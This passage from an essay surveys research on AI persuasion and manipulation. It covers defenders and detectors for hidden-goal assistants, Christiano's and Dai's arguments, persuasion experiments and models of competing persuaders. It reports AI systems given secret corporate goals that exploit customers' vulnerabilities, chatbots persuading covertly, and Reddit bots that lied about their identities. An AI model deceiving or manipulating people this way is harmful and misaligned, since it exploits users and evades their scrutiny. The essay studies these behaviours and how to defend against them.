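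Delay makes the defender's task harder too. Ana's adviser can't tell in the first week how a year of messages will change her. At the end of the year, the attacker can see whether she changed, but the adviser also needs to know whether she changed for good reasons, and still can't tell. Slow measurement gives everyone more time to build defences, but defenders still lack labels showing which changes happened for good reasons.

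### Building a defender from known attacks

A defender might look for a sign of manipulation that is easier to judge than legitimacy. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, using customer-service assistants with secret instructions. In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the airline told it to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept it.

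The researchers collected 619,600 replies from 15 models across 540 everyday decisions. Two other AIs judged whether each reply pushed the customer towards the company's choice, and whether it exploited something the customer had revealed. Pushing was easier to recognise than this unfair form of influence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the AIs scored 0.85 on pushing and 0.60 on exploitation, while two people who labelled 300 replies scored 0.90 and 0.69.

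Even so, the replies on which both AIs agreed were good enough to train a detector. The best one distinguished exploitative replies from other sales talk with 79 per cent accuracy, or 83 per cent when it could also read the customer's message. Guessing would be right half the time, and general-purpose AIs without this training managed 62 per cent at most. So premise 4 is too strong if it means that a defender can learn nothing until philosophers agree on a definition.

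The researchers had better labels for another task, detecting the secret instructions. They had written the instructions, so they knew the right answer for every reply. People who wanted to protect Ana could do the same by building their own attackers and recording which conversations involved a hidden goal. Their defender would then have an automatic score, as the attacker does.

Detectors worked better when they had seen the attacker's style before. Their score is the chance that they rate a reply with a hidden goal as more suspicious than one without, so 50 per cent is guessing. Detectors trained on assistants that pursued their goal openly scored about 95 per cent on similar replies. When the assistants had to hide the goal and sound neutral, the score fell to 61 per cent, and to 53 per cent for models the detectors hadn't seen. When the assistants had to persuade with plain facts alone,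 it was 48 per cent. The two human labellers did little better, correctly judging 56 and 66 per cent of a small set of neutral-sounding replies.

Training detectors on a mixture of styles that included hidden goals raised their score from 53 per cent to 84. Detectors still scored about 82 per cent on the neutral-sounding style when Jiang and colleagues left it out of the mixture and trained them on other disguises. This is encouraging for the defender, although an attacker can keep inventing disguises.

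A harder problem is that a hidden goal isn't necessarily manipulation. A friend who wants Ana to care more about animals may argue honestly without announcing that goal. The researchers in the experiment could also compare each model's advice with what it would recommend without instructions, but there is no neutral recommendation for how much a hen's pain should matter. A defender can't rely on counting suspicious techniques either, because Akbulut and colleagues found, with 10,101 participants, that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

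### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the training-signal argument in 2021 by questioning whether the defender needs separate labels. To choose a manipulative message, an attacker has to predict how it will affect Ana. If her adviser is equally capable, it can make the same prediction when the message arrives. Christiano therefore thought that recognising a harmful message takes about as much sophistication as writing one.

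This is clearest when the attacker writes many messages and sends the one it expects to work best. Ana's adviser would predict the same effect from that message. If the message would lead her to a false conclusion, the adviser could explain the mistake. If it was a threat, the adviser could help her respond as she would want to respond to threats in general.

Christiano supported this with a short derivation, which uses three quantities:

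- X is the judgement that Ana would reach after idealised deliberation.
- X′ is the judgement that she actually reaches.
- X″ is her AI's best estimate of X, on which the AI acts.

Suppose Ana's AI is estimating the weight, from 0 to 100, that she would give to hens' suffering after thinking under ideal conditions. Its best estimate is 40, which is also what it would expect her to say on an ordinary day. The animal-protection group then sends her a message that raises people's answers by 15 points on average, whatever the right answer is. After reading it, she says 55.

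If the AI knows about the 15 points, it subtracts them and keeps its estimate at 40. If Ana had said 65, her answer would have been 10 points higher than the AI expected, and the AI would have raised its estimate a little. If she had said 45, the AI would have lowered it. The group can predict that Ana's answer will rise, but not whether the AI's estimate will rise or fall.

The general result follows from the rules of probability. When the AI knows everything the attacker knows:

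attacker's expectation of X″ = attacker's expectation of X

The message doesn't change the right-hand side, because X is what Ana would conclude under ideal conditions, not what she concludes after reading her post. So no choice of message can move the AI's estimate in a direction the attacker can predict. The same rule limited the prosecutor, who could not change a rational judge's beliefs on average.

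Christiano added that a message with a predictable effect makes Ana's answer less informative. In an extreme case, if a speech brought every listener to 90 whatever the truth was, the AI would learn nothing from Ana's answer of 90 and should keep its estimate at 40.

The derivation protects X″ but not X′. Ana still believes 55, and she may vote, donate and talk to her friends based on that. Unless the AI can also explain to her why her answer changed, it has protected only what it does on her behalf.

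Christiano conceded three complications:

1. Nobody has a definition of the ideal process, so nobody knows exactly what X is. The numbers 40 and 15 in the example would be very hard to measure.

2. An AI that defers to Ana has to do more than treat her opinions as evidence. If she says 55 and it acts on 40, it is overruling her, even if it does so for her own good.

3. Other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, and the attacker may know things about those people that the AI doesn't. If several of Ana's friends come round to the same view, her AI may think that the view has something to recommend it. The group may know that it persuaded all of them with the same trick.

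Christiano also accepted that idealised deliberation is probably something people do together, which makes departures from it harder to define. The whole argument assumes that the defender is as capable as the attacker. Christiano thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it didn't seem especially hard in principle. He compared it to computer security.

### An attack that looks like a normal conversation

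Dai asked how the AI would work out how far a message leads Ana away from idealised deliberation. Dai worried about an attack in which an ordinary-looking conversation leads Ana to a false moral conclusion, and neither she nor her adviser can find the error.

In the example, the AI can predict that the message will raise Ana's answer by 15 points, but doesn't know whether to subtract them. The message might exploit a weakness in her thinking, or it might give her a good reason to care more about hens, one she would also have found under ideal conditions. In the second case, the AI's earlier estimate of 40 was too low. The attacker may not know which is true either, but it doesn't need to.

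Christiano said the derivation was meant for attacks on people who are going about their ordinary business and have left the hard moral questions until a safer time. Dai's case is different because people are trying to answer those questions together and can't avoid relying on one another. Christiano worried less that communities would fail to recover their trust in one another later than that people would keep arguing about morality in the meantime and tell their AIs not to protect them.

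But Christiano also thought that a capable defender could often detect Dai's attack after several messages. Suppose the attacker thinks of a few things a person might naturally say each time, and always sends the one that moves Ana furthest towards its conclusion. No single message looks strange, but the defender can notice that together they push in the same direction more strongly than chance would explain.

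Suppose the effects of natural messages on Ana follow a bell curve. An honest speaker sends one message at random. An attacker thinks of ten and sends the most effective one, whose effect is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the honest speaker's average.

If Ana's adviser knows the honest average, it needs only about four messages to expose the attacker. The average of four honest messages has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the attacker's average shift of 1.54 is about three standard deviations. An honest speaker would produce a shift that large about once in a thousand times.

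But the adviser may not know how persuasive an honest conversation about hens would be. Perhaps honest people who discuss the subject carefully usually do end up giving hens more weight. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the adviser's uncertainty about the honest average, and *n* the number of messages. Then the typical size of the warning sign, in standard deviations, is:

z = 1.54 / √(*s*² + 1/*n*)

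More messages make 1/*n* smaller, but they leave *s* unchanged. If a z of 3 is enough to expose the attacker, the adviser needs the following numbers of messages:

| Uncertainty about the honest average (*s*) | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 5 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 77 |
| 2 standard deviations | No number is enough |

In the last row, z cannot exceed 0.77, however long the conversation continues. Given what the adviser knows, more than one in five honest speakers would seem at least as one-sided as the attacker, so the adviser cannot tell the bias from a good case for the conclusion.

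The adviser could also check how much the messages vary. If the attacker always sends the best of ten messages, their standard deviation is about 0.6, compared with 1 for natural messages, and the adviser would eventually detect this. But the attacker could restore the normal variation by sending an unselected message a little over a quarter of the time. This would reduce its average advantage from 1.54 to about 1.1, which is still too small to notice when *s* is 2.

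Christiano described the same limit without the numbers. A capable defender can tell which of two messages would move Ana further. But it doesn't see the nine messages the attacker discarded, so it can't tell whether the tenth is surprisingly persuasive or whether honest discussion leads to the same conclusion. Christiano thought this problem could arise only when the right conclusion depends on something that other people know but Ana and her AI don't, or when the AI has to defer to a process that involves those people.

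That condition may be common for moral questions. According to Dai's fifth premise, Ana needs other people because they have had experiences and ideas that she hasn't. If she and her AI could already work out everything a conversation might teach her, she wouldn't need the conversation.

To reduce *s*, her adviser could study many conversations in which nobody was trying to steer anyone. It might find plenty about choosing a refund or a pension. For moral questions, it would have to find people whose views no persuader had already shaped, which gets harder as AIs write more of what people read. Defence is therefore easier when there is a long, trustworthy record of honest discussion, and it is hardest when a moral question is new.

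### Showing Ana the other side

Shah suggested a defence that doesn't depend on detecting the attacker. Ana's AI may not know that somebody selected a letter for its effect on her, but it may know strong counterarguments that the letter leaves out. It could tell her that the letter looks one-sided and offer to show her those counterarguments. It could also tell her that a different letter would have convinced her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read this one.

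Dai objected that bad counterarguments can also persuade people. A capable AI would almost always know a persuasive reply, whether the original argument was good or bad, so its warning would appear on nearly everything. If it appeared on 95 per cent of honest letters and 95 per cent of manipulative ones, it would not help Ana tell them apart.

Reading the counterarguments might not be safe either. Ana's AI would have found them by looking for whatever could persuade her, which is also how the attacker found the original letter. A careless reader could end up with a worse view than before. Dai thought that Ana's friends might also become afraid to send her their ideas, in case her AI talked her into the opposite conclusion.

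The AI could avoid this by choosing the best counterarguments instead of the most persuasive ones. But then it would need to tell good moral arguments from bad ones, which is the ability it lacked.

Shah's second warning is more useful than Dai's objection suggests. If Ana learns that letters on either side could convince her, she learns that feeling convinced is weak evidence on this question. She might then wait before acting, or hold her new opinion less firmly. This would protect her from a sudden conversion, but she still wouldn't know which opinion to hold. If she did this with every moral question, she would never change her mind.

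Shah acknowledged that the proposal fails if the letter also persuades the AI and the AI knows of no counterarguments, but saw no particular reason to expect this. Shah also expected AIs to be capable of the kind of philosophical reasoning that people do, and didn't think the lack of an agreed way to check the answers mattered much. Dai found this plausible, but wasn't certain enough of it to stop worrying.

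### Whether defence needs the same abilities

Christiano's reply implies that an adviser as capable as the attacker has a good chance of protecting Ana. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short post about AIs that threaten human survival, proposes a related thesis, that a defending AI needs broadly all the abilities of the AIs it defends against. It may need more or less skill than they have, and it may need extra abilities. The post presents the thesis as roughly right but perhaps too strong.

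It gives two analogies. Police who fight terrorists need to handle guns and find weak points, as terrorists do, but also to track suspects. Computer security experts understand the same systems as hackers, and people from either group could often do the other's job. Attackers and defenders both need to understand the target accurately and search it for weaknesses.

If this also holds for persuasion, Ana's adviser must know how to manipulate her. It won't see why the comparison between hens and dogs was chosen for her unless it understands which fears and memories would move her. That makes the adviser dangerous, because a group that took control of it would gain a highly skilled persuader that already knew her well and had her trust.

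The post also gives a reason why the thesis might be false. An attacker has to find only one weakness, while a defender has to make sure there are none, but the defender can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks instead of searching for weaknesses one at a time. In formal verification, for example, programmers prove mathematically that software behaves as it should. In the discussion under *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, its author cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers protected it this way, using very different skills from those needed for hacking.

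The same discussion compares the symmetry thesis with the strategy-stealing assumption. The thesis holds that the defender must be at least as capable as the attacker, while the assumption holds that the defender need not be any more capable, at least if its side starts with most of the resources. The author thought neither was entirely right.

Both concern how capable the defender is, but Dai's objection would remain even if Ana's adviser matched all the attacker's abilities. The adviser could predict her reactions just as well and still not know which ones she ought to have. Computer security rarely has this problem. The owner of a bank account can usually say which payments were unauthorised, and the developers of seL4 could specify what their software should do before proving that it did so. Nobody can write a similar specification for how Ana's values should develop.

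## How far AI can change people's minds

An attacker only needs an AI that can change Ana's mind, without having to specify how her values should develop. Researchers have tested how well AIs can change people's minds in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. The largest experiments concern opinions about government policy. Some also measure what people do afterwards, but we can learn little from them about values.

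### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for that position, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The result is a percentage-point effect, meaning the average shift on this scale compared with a control group, which here chatted with an AI about something non-political.

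| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, where it did slightly better than its average across all three.

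The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers coached them with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours with it, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their 1-point gain in persuasion could have been due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

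The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write about as little as the debaters and take as long to reply. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

The fourth experiment, which Clark described in *Import AI*, measured what people did by letting them give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, cautioned that people who give away part of a pound may behave differently when making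 a real donation.

### Persuasion that looks like informing

The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the human persuaders because it provided more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AIs and people.

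They could not tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or listeners may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. If that is the reason, an attacker who sent Ana enough arguments could find the one about dogs without knowing anything about her childhood.

Earlier experiments that assigned the AI's method at random support the importance of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two methods that psychologists recommend, presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own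 moral values and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their experiences), did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

The most effective known method of persuasion therefore looks like informing people. By the definitions of El-Sayed and colleagues, giving someone relevant facts is rational persuasion, and Ana's adviser would have no obvious reason to object to any single message. This supports Dai's fourth premise, that defenders cannot easily tell manipulation from useful information. It also makes the persuasion less worrying, since some of the people who changed their minds had presumably learned something. But the AI was instructed to argue for one side, so the facts they learned were selected to favor that side, as in the earlier one-sided list, though there were more of them.

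Fact-checking would help Ana less than one might expect. In the 2025 experiments, the combination of model, instructions and training designed to be most persuasive moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. It made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. Each extra claim in these experiments was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal and her adviser deleted all the false claims, about seven per conversation, the effect would fall by only about 2 points.

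False claims do not seem to be why these conversations persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People in the 2026 experiments were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up.

### Training an AI to persuade

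The 2025 experiments also included an AI that learns from whether people change their minds, like the attacker in Dai's third premise. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a scoring model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. Christiano had imagined an attacker that works the same way.

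This selection raised the effect of two freely downloadable models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer. A group that wanted to avoid a large company's rules against manipulation could therefore have built a model that persuasive itself. The big companies' own models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A simpler kind of training, in which models copied the style of successful conversations, produced no clear gain.

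Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The more persuasive version was also less accurate, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Selecting replies for persuasiveness also made the downloadable models less accurate, but only by about 2 points. The evidence suggests that these errors are a by-product of making more claims in each reply.

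Tailoring messages to the listener added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages customised for the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So there is little evidence so far that AI will work out each person's weak spot. However, the models in the 2025 experiments had at most a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party. An AI that had read someone's messages for years would have far more to work with.

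### Persuading voters

Conversations of three to five rounds with an AI shifted voters' preferences by much more than political advertisements usually do, even though opinions about candidates in a real election might be harder to change because people have already heard a great deal about them. Hause Lin and colleagues reported this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), which studied voters in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025 and in a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

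According to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the AI was much less persuasive when the researchers told it to make no factual claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, pointed out that its claims were not always accurate, especially when it argued for right-wing positions. It had been told to be truthful, so the two sides of a campaign could use the same honest-seeming tool and still spread different amounts of falsehood. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) noted that it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

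Newer models also persuade people better than advertisements do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven such models on 19,145 people. But all the evidence so far comes from AIs that mostly argued with facts, and a group that wanted to manipulate Ana might use worse methods.

### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

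Akbulut and colleagues tested how far AI can change people's minds in nine Google DeepMind studies in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious food supplements. Some then talked with the company's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. For one group, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group read information cards instead of talking to an AI.

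The researchers looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model used at least one in 30.3 per cent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. Both versions changed more policy opinions than the cards did, and got more people to agree to sign a petition. Although the version told to manipulate used tactics more than three times as often, the researchers found no difference between the two versions on these measures.

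Results on the other subjects were more mixed. In finance, both versions of the AI persuaded more people than the cards did to reverse their preference and to stake some of a bonus on their choice. The instruction to manipulate changed only how many people became surer of a preference they already had. In health, the instruction led more people to reverse their preference. But the version without it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences, possibly because safety training made the model dull on medical subjects. Indian participants also responded differently from British and American ones on almost every measure, so the British results above may not hold everywhere.

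People changed their minds less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made the person doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference. The AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The study did not test the effect of selective disclosure, the tactic that matters most for Ana, because everyone received one-sided information, including the people who only read cards. The experiments measured how much the eight tactics they did test, such as fear and guilt, added to a one-sided case, which was usually not much.

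### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

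In the first group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The second and third groups had an ordinary chatbot, but at the end the third group also had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion would have changed it by about 1 point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero.

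One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers added a daily economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw it mentioned. They had chosen basic income because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. Abortion would have been much harder to bring in, since it came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations.

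But rarity explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction led about half the group to receive at least one persuasive message. If each of them had moved as far as people did after the open conversation, the average shift across the whole group would have been about 0.18 standard deviations, five times the real figure, so the messages themselves must have been weak. A typical conversation in the first group contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation, and people who received more of these messages were no more persuaded.

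Hidden persuasion worked better when the conversation was about the subject on which the chatbot was trying to change opinions. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Their opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An AI can therefore persuade people while hiding its purpose, if they are willing to talk about the subject at length.

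The hidden instructions also made people in the first group a little more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and a little less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they did not trust it measurably less or use it less during the experiment, so a company that cared more about influence than about recommendations might accept these drawbacks.

The researchers thought the true effect could be smaller or larger than the one they measured. Few people have firm views on basic income, and views on a more divisive issue would probably be harder to change. But the chatbot had no special training in persuasion, it was instructed to be restrained, and people knew they were in a study.

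The result is most relevant to the free assistant that the growth party offered Ana, which helps with lesson plans and waits for a chance to influence her. It would get few chances. In one week of September 2026, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude. But in Dai's attack the whole conversation is a moral discussion, so an AI that writes to Ana in the name of a friend who likes to argue about right and wrong doesn't have to wait for her to mention the subject.

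### From the laboratory to the world

AI persuasion has had large effects in experiments but no obvious effects in politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) called the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have agreed to pay attention and probably don't hold their views very strongly. In the American midterm elections of 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of this, but they lost heavily and did about four points worse than their polls in key races.

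That is weak evidence about persuasive conversations, because advertisements made with AI are not conversations and parties lose elections for many reasons. Tadepalli's figures on text messages are stronger evidence. In one campaign that used chatbots to contact voters, only 1.7 per cent of the voters replied. Even if those who replied had shifted by 21 points, as in the open conversation about basic income, the vote among everyone contacted would have changed by less than half a point.

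Simon also thought that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whose figures Simon cited, estimated that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. By that estimate, a campaign using AI could persuade between a third more and about twice as many people for the same money, which is a useful but not overwhelming advantage in the economists' contests.

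Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, defined persuasion to include building relationships and inventing ideologies, and guessed that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in this broad sense. Linch gave more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, but acknowledged that published experiments use older models and may not show everything a model can do.

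One test outside the laboratory had the opposite result. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98 per cent of human users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. People on this forum have already decided to listen, so the result fits the view that the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people's attention. It also suggests that attention is easiest to get from people like Ana, who are unsure of their views and look for discussion.

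### Accounts that pretend to agree

A group could also use AI to make a view look popular. Suppose the growth party runs 200 accounts that pose as teachers. They have different histories, quarrel about small things and complain about marking, and over a year most of them come to judge policies by wealth. Even if none of them persuades Ana directly, she may change her mind because sensible people like her seem to be changing theirs. Christiano conceded that this kind of evidence could mislead even her adviser.

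The experiments above provide little evidence about this danger, because each involved one persuader and one listener. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledged that their method only partly covers the manipulation of groups. Evidence about real campaigns is mostly reassuring, but it is bound to look that way because investigators can report only the fake accounts they have detected. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none had gained a real audience. According to Tadepalli, many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also doubted that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China had changed any minds.

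### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had discussed policy with an AI or a human five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months later.

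More of the effect survives over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in opinions on policy. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which talking with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the reduction was still there two months later.

An attacker could respond by talking to Ana again. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves her by 10 points and that 40 per cent of any shift survives until the next one. Her total shift just after each conversation would level off near 16.7 points, because she would lose 10 points between conversations and gain 10 in the next. At that rate of fading, almost nothing would be left of the shift from one conversation after ten months, but the follow-up found 1.9 points, so a small part of the change seems to last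 much longer than the rest. If every conversation left 1.9 lasting points, ten of them would leave 19. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research, and in a campaign that lasts years it may matter more than the effect of any single conversation.

### What the experiments say about values

Policy opinions depend on both facts and values, and the experiments seldom separate them. Someone who supports a farming subsidy more strongly after hearing 37 factual claims may only have new beliefs about what the subsidy does. Since factual claims were the most effective method, much of the measured change is probably in beliefs about facts. The experiments on money and supplements reveal even less about values, because almost everyone wants to be richer and sleep better. A donation to Save the Children doesn't necessarily show a change in values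 either, because the AI was instructed to explain what a gift would achieve, and donors may have cared about children just as much before.

A 2026 experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested moral views more directly. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance. A moral stance is closer to what Dai had in mind than an opinion on a subsidy, but people can change their stance on a particular case without changing what they care about in general.

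To test Dai's claim, researchers would have to find people who agree on the facts about hens, measure how much animal suffering they would accept for cheaper eggs, and let an AI talk with them about it for a year or more. Long after the last conversation, they would have to measure the same trade-off again. None of the experiments described here came close. The longest attempt at persuasion lasted eight weeks and concerned a monthly government payment.

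## Whether rival persuaders correct each other

In most of these experiments, each listener heard from a single persuader. Ana hears from three, and each has a reason to expose the others. The growth party's AI can tell her about the farmer's improvements if the animal-protection group leaves them out, and the group can correct the figure if the party exaggerates the cost of better sheds. The hope is that having many AIs will protect listeners the way opposing lawyers protect a jury.

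### Rivals who can hide facts but not invent them

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common view that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the listener can verify what the parties tell her, so they can leave things out but cannot lie. A sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition, because she can assume the worst about anything left out, as Ana did with the farm scores. A naive listener takes everything at face value. Competition does not protect her in general, but it does if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Roughly, this means that whenever missing facts would lead her to the wrong choice, someone who has those facts prefers the choice she would make if she knew everything.

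Rival persuaders can correct each other in the farm inspection described earlier. Ana heard only the three bad findings out of ten and was 77 per cent sure that the farm was cruel, when all ten together supported only 16 per cent. Suppose the farmer has seen the same inspection and tells her about the seven good findings. If she takes these at face value too, she ends up at 16 per cent. She doesn't need to know how many things the group checked, or even suspect that it was hiding anything. But if nobody gained from defending the farm, she would stay at 77 per cent.

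In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) studied persuaders who choose what to investigate, like the prosecutor who won 60 convictions when only 30 defendants were guilty. They found that competition can increase or reduce the information a listener gets. Competition is certain to reveal at least as much as collusion only if each persuader can add any further information to what the others provide.

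Suppose a defence lawyer joins the prosecutor in the courtroom example. When the evidence leaves the judge 50 per cent sure of guilt, she convicts, so the defence lawyer gains by investigating further, which would free half of these defendants. When the evidence leaves her 20 per cent sure, she acquits, so the prosecutor gains by investigating further, which would send a fifth of these defendants to prison. At least one lawyer has a reason to keep investigating until the judge is certain about every defendant. She then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones, whereas she made 30 mistakes when she heard only the prosecutor.

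Competing persuaders may reveal less than cooperating ones when a single persuader cannot add information alone. Suppose two charities each hold half of a coded inspection report, and each half is meaningless without the other. Neither charity gains by publishing first, so both halves may stay secret, even if the charities would have published them had they worked together.

In an experimental paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye compared a single human persuader with two who competed by revealing information in turn. The two together revealed more than the single persuader did, and the first of them relied less on the kind of noisy evidence the prosecutor used.

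All these persuaders have to tell the truth, but *Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) considers two fully informed persuaders with opposed interests who can lie. If lying has no downside for them, the listener learns nothing, because she has no reason to believe either one. In Vaccari's model, a lie is worse for the liar the further it is from the truth, for example because it takes more effort or puts their reputation at greater risk. Each persuader then sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When their reports conflict, the listener knows that at least one is false and that the truth is somewhere in between, but she cannot always work out where. Competition therefore gives her only part of the truth, and she will probably get less of it if AI makes convincing lies easier to produce.

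### Advisers with different biases

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked whether a person could do well with several AI advisers when none of them shares her interests. They proved that she can if her interests lie within the range spanned by theirs. Suppose that *u* is the user's score for an outcome, and *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on are the AIs' scores for the same outcome. The condition is that some set of weights, none negative and all adding up to 1, makes this true for every action in every situation:

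*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + a constant = *u*, with an error of at most ε

In equilibrium, when no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the user then does almost as well as she would with one perfectly aligned AI, losing at most 2ε. She doesn't have to know the weights, as long as they exist.

Their main example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. In a version with invented numbers, some patients need drug X and others need drug Y. The doctor scores 10 for giving a patient the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each company's AI gets the same score as the doctor, plus 12 points whenever the doctor prescribes that company's drug.

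| | Needs X, gets X | Needs X, gets Y | Needs Y, gets X | Needs Y, gets Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **AI of X's maker** | 22 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| **AI of Y's maker** | 10 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| **Average of the two AIs** | 16 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

Both AIs are badly misaligned, since each prefers its own drug for every patient. But the average of their scores is always the doctor's score plus 6, so the condition holds exactly, with a weight of one half on each AI.

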